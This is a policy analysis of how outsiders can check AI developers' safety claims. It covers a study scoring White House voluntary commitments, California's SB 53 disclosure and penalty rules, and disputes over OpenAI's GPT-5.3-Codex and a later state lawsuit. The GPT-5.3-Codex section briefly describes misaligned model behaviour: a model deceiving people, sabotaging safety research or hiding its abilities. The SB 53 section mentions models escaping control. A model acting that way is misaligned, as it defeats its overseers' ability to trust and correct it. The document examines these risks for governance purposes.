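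They accept that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report could later be used against them. This seems optimistic, because a written record deters false statements only if someone can later check it against the facts, and outsiders have few facts to check it against when a model never leaves the company.

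They also warn that pressure to publish may discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, since a developer cannot be made to disclose a problem it never found. Confidential reviews could reduce this pressure, but they help readers only if the reviewer can comment publicly.

### Promises to the White House

Readers can also check a safety promise against the facts. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting on safety. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

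They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers scored every question independently and agreed on 75.6% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. Scores for different commitments need to be interpreted differently.

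| Commitment | Average score | What affects its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92.2% | Companies that made no such models got full marks, and the eight that did make them averaged 83.9% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | A reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it |
| Protecting model weights | About 17% | Publishing the details could help thieves |

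The paper's results section gives a score of 22.9% for protecting weights, but the individual company scores match the 17% in its summary. Eleven companies got no points, three got two out of three, and the other two can only have got one each.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A zero is therefore good evidence of a broken promise only if a company that kept the promise would probably have said so.

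For example, only Anthropic earned the point for having a programme to detect staff who might steal weights. Suppose that eight of the sixteen companies had one, and seven kept it secret for security reasons. Seven of the 15 companies that scored zero would then have a programme, so a zero would lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a company has one only from 50% to about 47%. Finding no published reward scheme is much stronger evidence that none exists, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has a strong reason to advertise the reward.

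The researchers gave companies points for useful steps even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The scores also do not show whether companies acted because of the promise or would have done the same without it.

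Part of the problem was vague wording. The companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which could mean a larger budget, the power to stop a release, or almost nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that companies report publicly on their progress, for example after six months.

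### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some safety promises legally binding. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The table lists the clauses most relevant to public statements, based on the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Subject | What the law says | What it means for Lab A |
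|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates | Lab A must count the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training |
| Statements about risk | No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk | Lab A may not write "our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" if its tests suggest otherwise |
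| Statements about the framework | A large developer may not make such a statement about following its framework | This covers "it stayed below our threshold" if the threshold is part of the framework |
| Exception | The ban does not cover a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances | A wrong result from a careful test is probably safe, but one that nobody checked may not be |
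| Redactions | A developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Lab A may remove the design of its harness, but not a result that merely embarrasses it |
| Explaining redactions | It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | "Eleven words removed: trade secret" is a start, and "design of the test harness" would be better |
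| Keeping the original | It must keep the unredacted information for five years | An investigator could later check whether the eleven words described a harness |
| Penalty | A large developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity | The limit is the same however much Lab A earns |
| Enforcement | Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty | A hospital harmed by the model cannot use this penalty clause |

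The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

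A human hacker who directs Lab A's model at every step might therefore fall outside the definition. If so, a false claim that the model is useless to human hackers would not be a statement about catastrophic risk. If Lab A is a large developer, the ban on false statements about its framework could still cover the claim, because the framework probably includes a cyber threshold. That ban does not apply to smaller developers. The penalty clause does not mention them either, so a smaller developer that made a false statement about catastrophic risk would face no penalty under it.

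Unlike the ban on half-truths in US securities law, SB 53 also prohibits staying silent about some things. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments its framework requires, their results and how far any outside evaluators were involved. Lab A could not leave out a bad result from such an assessment. It might still omit a test it had run for another purpose, unless the omission made the rest of the report misleading.

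Nobody has to check a redaction before publication. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators dropped the audits to address objections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also moved assessments of internally used models from public reports into confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services.

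### What the public and regulators see

New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also separate public information from confidential reports. The entries for both in this table follow Charnock and colleagues' account.

| Rules | What the public sees | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The framework, and a report on each new model with any redactions explained | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents |
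| RAISE Act | The framework, which must address risk from internal use | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months |
| EU code | The framework | A report on how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to build or test other models, and reports of serious incidents |

SB 53 and the EU code set similar deadlines for reporting incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on severity.

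Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should publish about models they use internally. California exempts the summaries and incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual incident report, but with the details anonymised and combined.

If Lab A announced that its internal models had caused no serious incidents, a state official, but not a reader, could compare the statement with Lab A's own reports. The official might find a contradiction, but would learn little about an incident that Lab A had not reported to anyone.

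### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 led to an early dispute over SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. The group reads the framework as requiring safeguards against *misalignment* for any model at the High level for cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The refusals and monitoring that OpenAI described mainly address misuse by people.

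OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The system card explained this reading. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, that its internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

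Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led international tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The framework's drafters may have intended OpenAI's reading, but an explanation published with the release is weak evidence that they did. An internal document dated before the tests would be much better evidence, for the same reason that Lab A should set its threshold before seeing the score.

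The claim about autonomy is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the system card, where OpenAI describes the model as making "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". OpenAI may use "long-range autonomy" to mean something more demanding, but then it needs to say how much more. It also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cyber capability because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the lack of a positive result on autonomy as enough to go without the extra safeguards, even though it had no definitive test.

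SB 53 separates the question of whether OpenAI followed its framework from the question of whether its public claim to have done so was materially false or misleading. The good-faith exception applies only to statements. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could argue that its claim of compliance was an honest and reasonable mistake, but the exception would not excuse its failure to follow the framework.

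#### Later allegations and the state's lawsuit

According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), the Midas Project made a related complaint in September, saying that OpenAI had not published the risk levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra required by its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had published this second document in May, and it requires a level from one to three in each of four categories. OpenAI said that it complied with the law, that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

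The missing levels matter most for loss of control, one of the four categories. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework, the older system, does not assess it separately. If so, readers cannot get the missing information there, even if OpenAI assessed the risk internally.

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over a different event, the attack on Hugging Face in July. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public and tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports the state's further claim that OpenAI had assured the public it tested experimental models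 under strict controls and constant oversight.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

The suit relies on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Neither Engadget nor the Associated Press mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex, so the February allegation still appears unresolved.

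The suit also shows why access to unredacted documents matters. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the accusation is accurate, the state had little more evidence for checking OpenAI's statements than an ordinary reader has. SB 53's rule on keeping originals preserves evidence, but an investigator still has to obtain it.

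### Honest mistakes, vagueness and silence

SB 53 exempts false statements about risk that were both sincere and reasonable. Without this exception, the law would punish a developer that tested carefully but was wrong. The cases below suggest how the exception might apply to Lab A.

| What happened | Whether the exception would probably apply |
|---|---|
| Lab A used the best methods it knew, and another team later found a much better one | Yes |
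| Lab A's press officer sincerely announced a low score without asking the engineers, who knew it was wrong | Probably not, because a careful company would have asked |
| Lab A used a harness that its own staff had called too weak, and did not say so | Probably not |
| Lab A followed a plausible reading of an unclear rule, and said which reading it had used | Perhaps, depending on when it adopted that reading |

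The reasonableness requirement gives developers an incentive to keep dated records and to have the staff who ran a test check the wording of any public claim about it. The requirement will be harder to apply where experts disagree about what counts as careful testing. A company could then defend a weak test by showing that its rivals' tests were just as weak.

Developers' freedom to write their own frameworks encourages vagueness more than the exception does, because a promise that readers can check carries more legal risk than a vague one. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Lab A could promise to "apply appropriate safeguards to models with dangerous cyber skills", and almost nothing it did would clearly break that promise. If it instead promised to "keep any model that solves twenty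 exercises off the market until Reviewer R has tested its safeguards", anyone who saw the score and the release date could detect a breach.

Courts could reduce this advantage by interpreting ambiguities in a framework against the company that wrote it, as they often do with contracts. Legislators could require each framework to state what would trigger a safeguard and what evidence would show that the developer had applied it, much as Wang and colleagues recommend for voluntary commitments.

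Liability can make developers say less, but SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their assessments. They can still leave out voluntary details, such as the number of attempts or the results of tests outside their framework. Readers often need these details, but each one gives critics something to challenge.

The penalty alone seems too small to deter a company of this size from making public statements. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a 2% risk of the full penalty would cost $20,000 on average. The penalty may also be too small to deter a profitable lie. Several violations would cost more, and a developer may worry more about its reputation or about other lawsuits that quote its statements.

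In February, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published a system card that listed the weaknesses of its cyber tests in detail. Such caveats can protect a developer by helping to show that its conclusion was reasonable. But OpenAI also relied on an ambiguity in its framework to explain why it had not applied the disputed safeguards. The law could reward the caveats without rewarding the ambiguity if it gave extra protection to developers that made specific, dated claims and promptly corrected any errors they found.
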